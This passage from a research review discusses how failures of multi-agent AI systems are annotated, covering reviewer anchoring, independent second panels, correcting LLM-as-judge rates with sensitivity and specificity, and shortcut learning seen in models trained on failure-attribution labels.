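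Reviewers should not see a suggested culprit before they answer. The anchoring experiments make this a sensible precaution, but nobody seems to have measured how much a suggestion changes labels of AI failures. The organizers could measure this by showing a suggestion to a random half of the reviewers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues offer a useful compromise for long traces. They had a language model write factual summaries to help annotators navigate the trace, without judging what had gone wrong, and required annotators to support their labels with the original trace. A summary can still influence annotators by leaving something out.

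The most informative check is a second panel that labels the same failures without contact with the first. Hofer's comparison of physicians in different pairs shows how useful this is in medicine. None of the four sources in the table reports a comparison between two groups that separately settled on final labels for the same AI failures. Labeling every failure twice would double the work, but a sample of perhaps 100 failures would be enough for a rough estimate.

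### Language models as annotators

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers have a language model do most of the work and use people to check it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct the resulting figures when each question has a yes-or-no answer. The correction uses the model's sensitivity, which is how often it says yes when humans say yes, and its specificity, which is how often it says no when humans say no:

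corrected rate = (model's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model labels the checking agent "at fault" in half of 1,000 failed runs. People then label 200 other runs and find the agent at fault in 100 of them. The model's labels match 90% of the human "at fault" labels and 70% of the human "not at fault" labels. The corrected rate is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 33%. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 21% to 44%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of human labels, so using the model to label more runs would hardly narrow the interval.

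The correction brings the model's rate into line with the humans', whether or not the humans are right. If outcome bias makes reviewers blame the checking agent too often, the corrected rate will be too high as well. Lee and colleagues assume that people either agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure, and leave disagreement itself to future work. The method also corrects only the overall rate. It can't show which of the 500 accusations were wrong, so it can't supply a benchmark's labels.

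Researchers sometimes check an automated method against very few human labels. Cemri and colleagues tested their language model against labels from the last round of their agreement study, which covered only five traces, or 70 yes-or-no decisions about types of failure. With worked examples in its instructions, the model matched the human labels on 94% of these decisions, but it missed 23% of the failures that people had recorded. Most types of failure are absent from any one trace, so a model could match most of the labels by usually answering no.

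How well people can correct a model's labels also depends on which labels they check. The reviewers for *ReCast* examined the 384 runs on which the three models had not produced a consensus label. This finds doubtful labels efficiently, but it misses mistakes that all three models share, because those labels are unanimous. Reviewing a random sample of the 766 unanimous labels would show how common such mistakes are.

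Training a model to reproduce labels can also teach it a shortcut, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* shows with planted errors. In one set of runs, the agent's recorded reasoning happened to stop at the planted error. Models trained on labels from these runs named the right step at least 99.7% of the time. When the researchers filled in the missing reasoning after the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9. The trained models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. A model trained on human labels could similarly learn its annotators' habits, such as blaming whichever agent acted last, and agree with them closely for the wrong reason.
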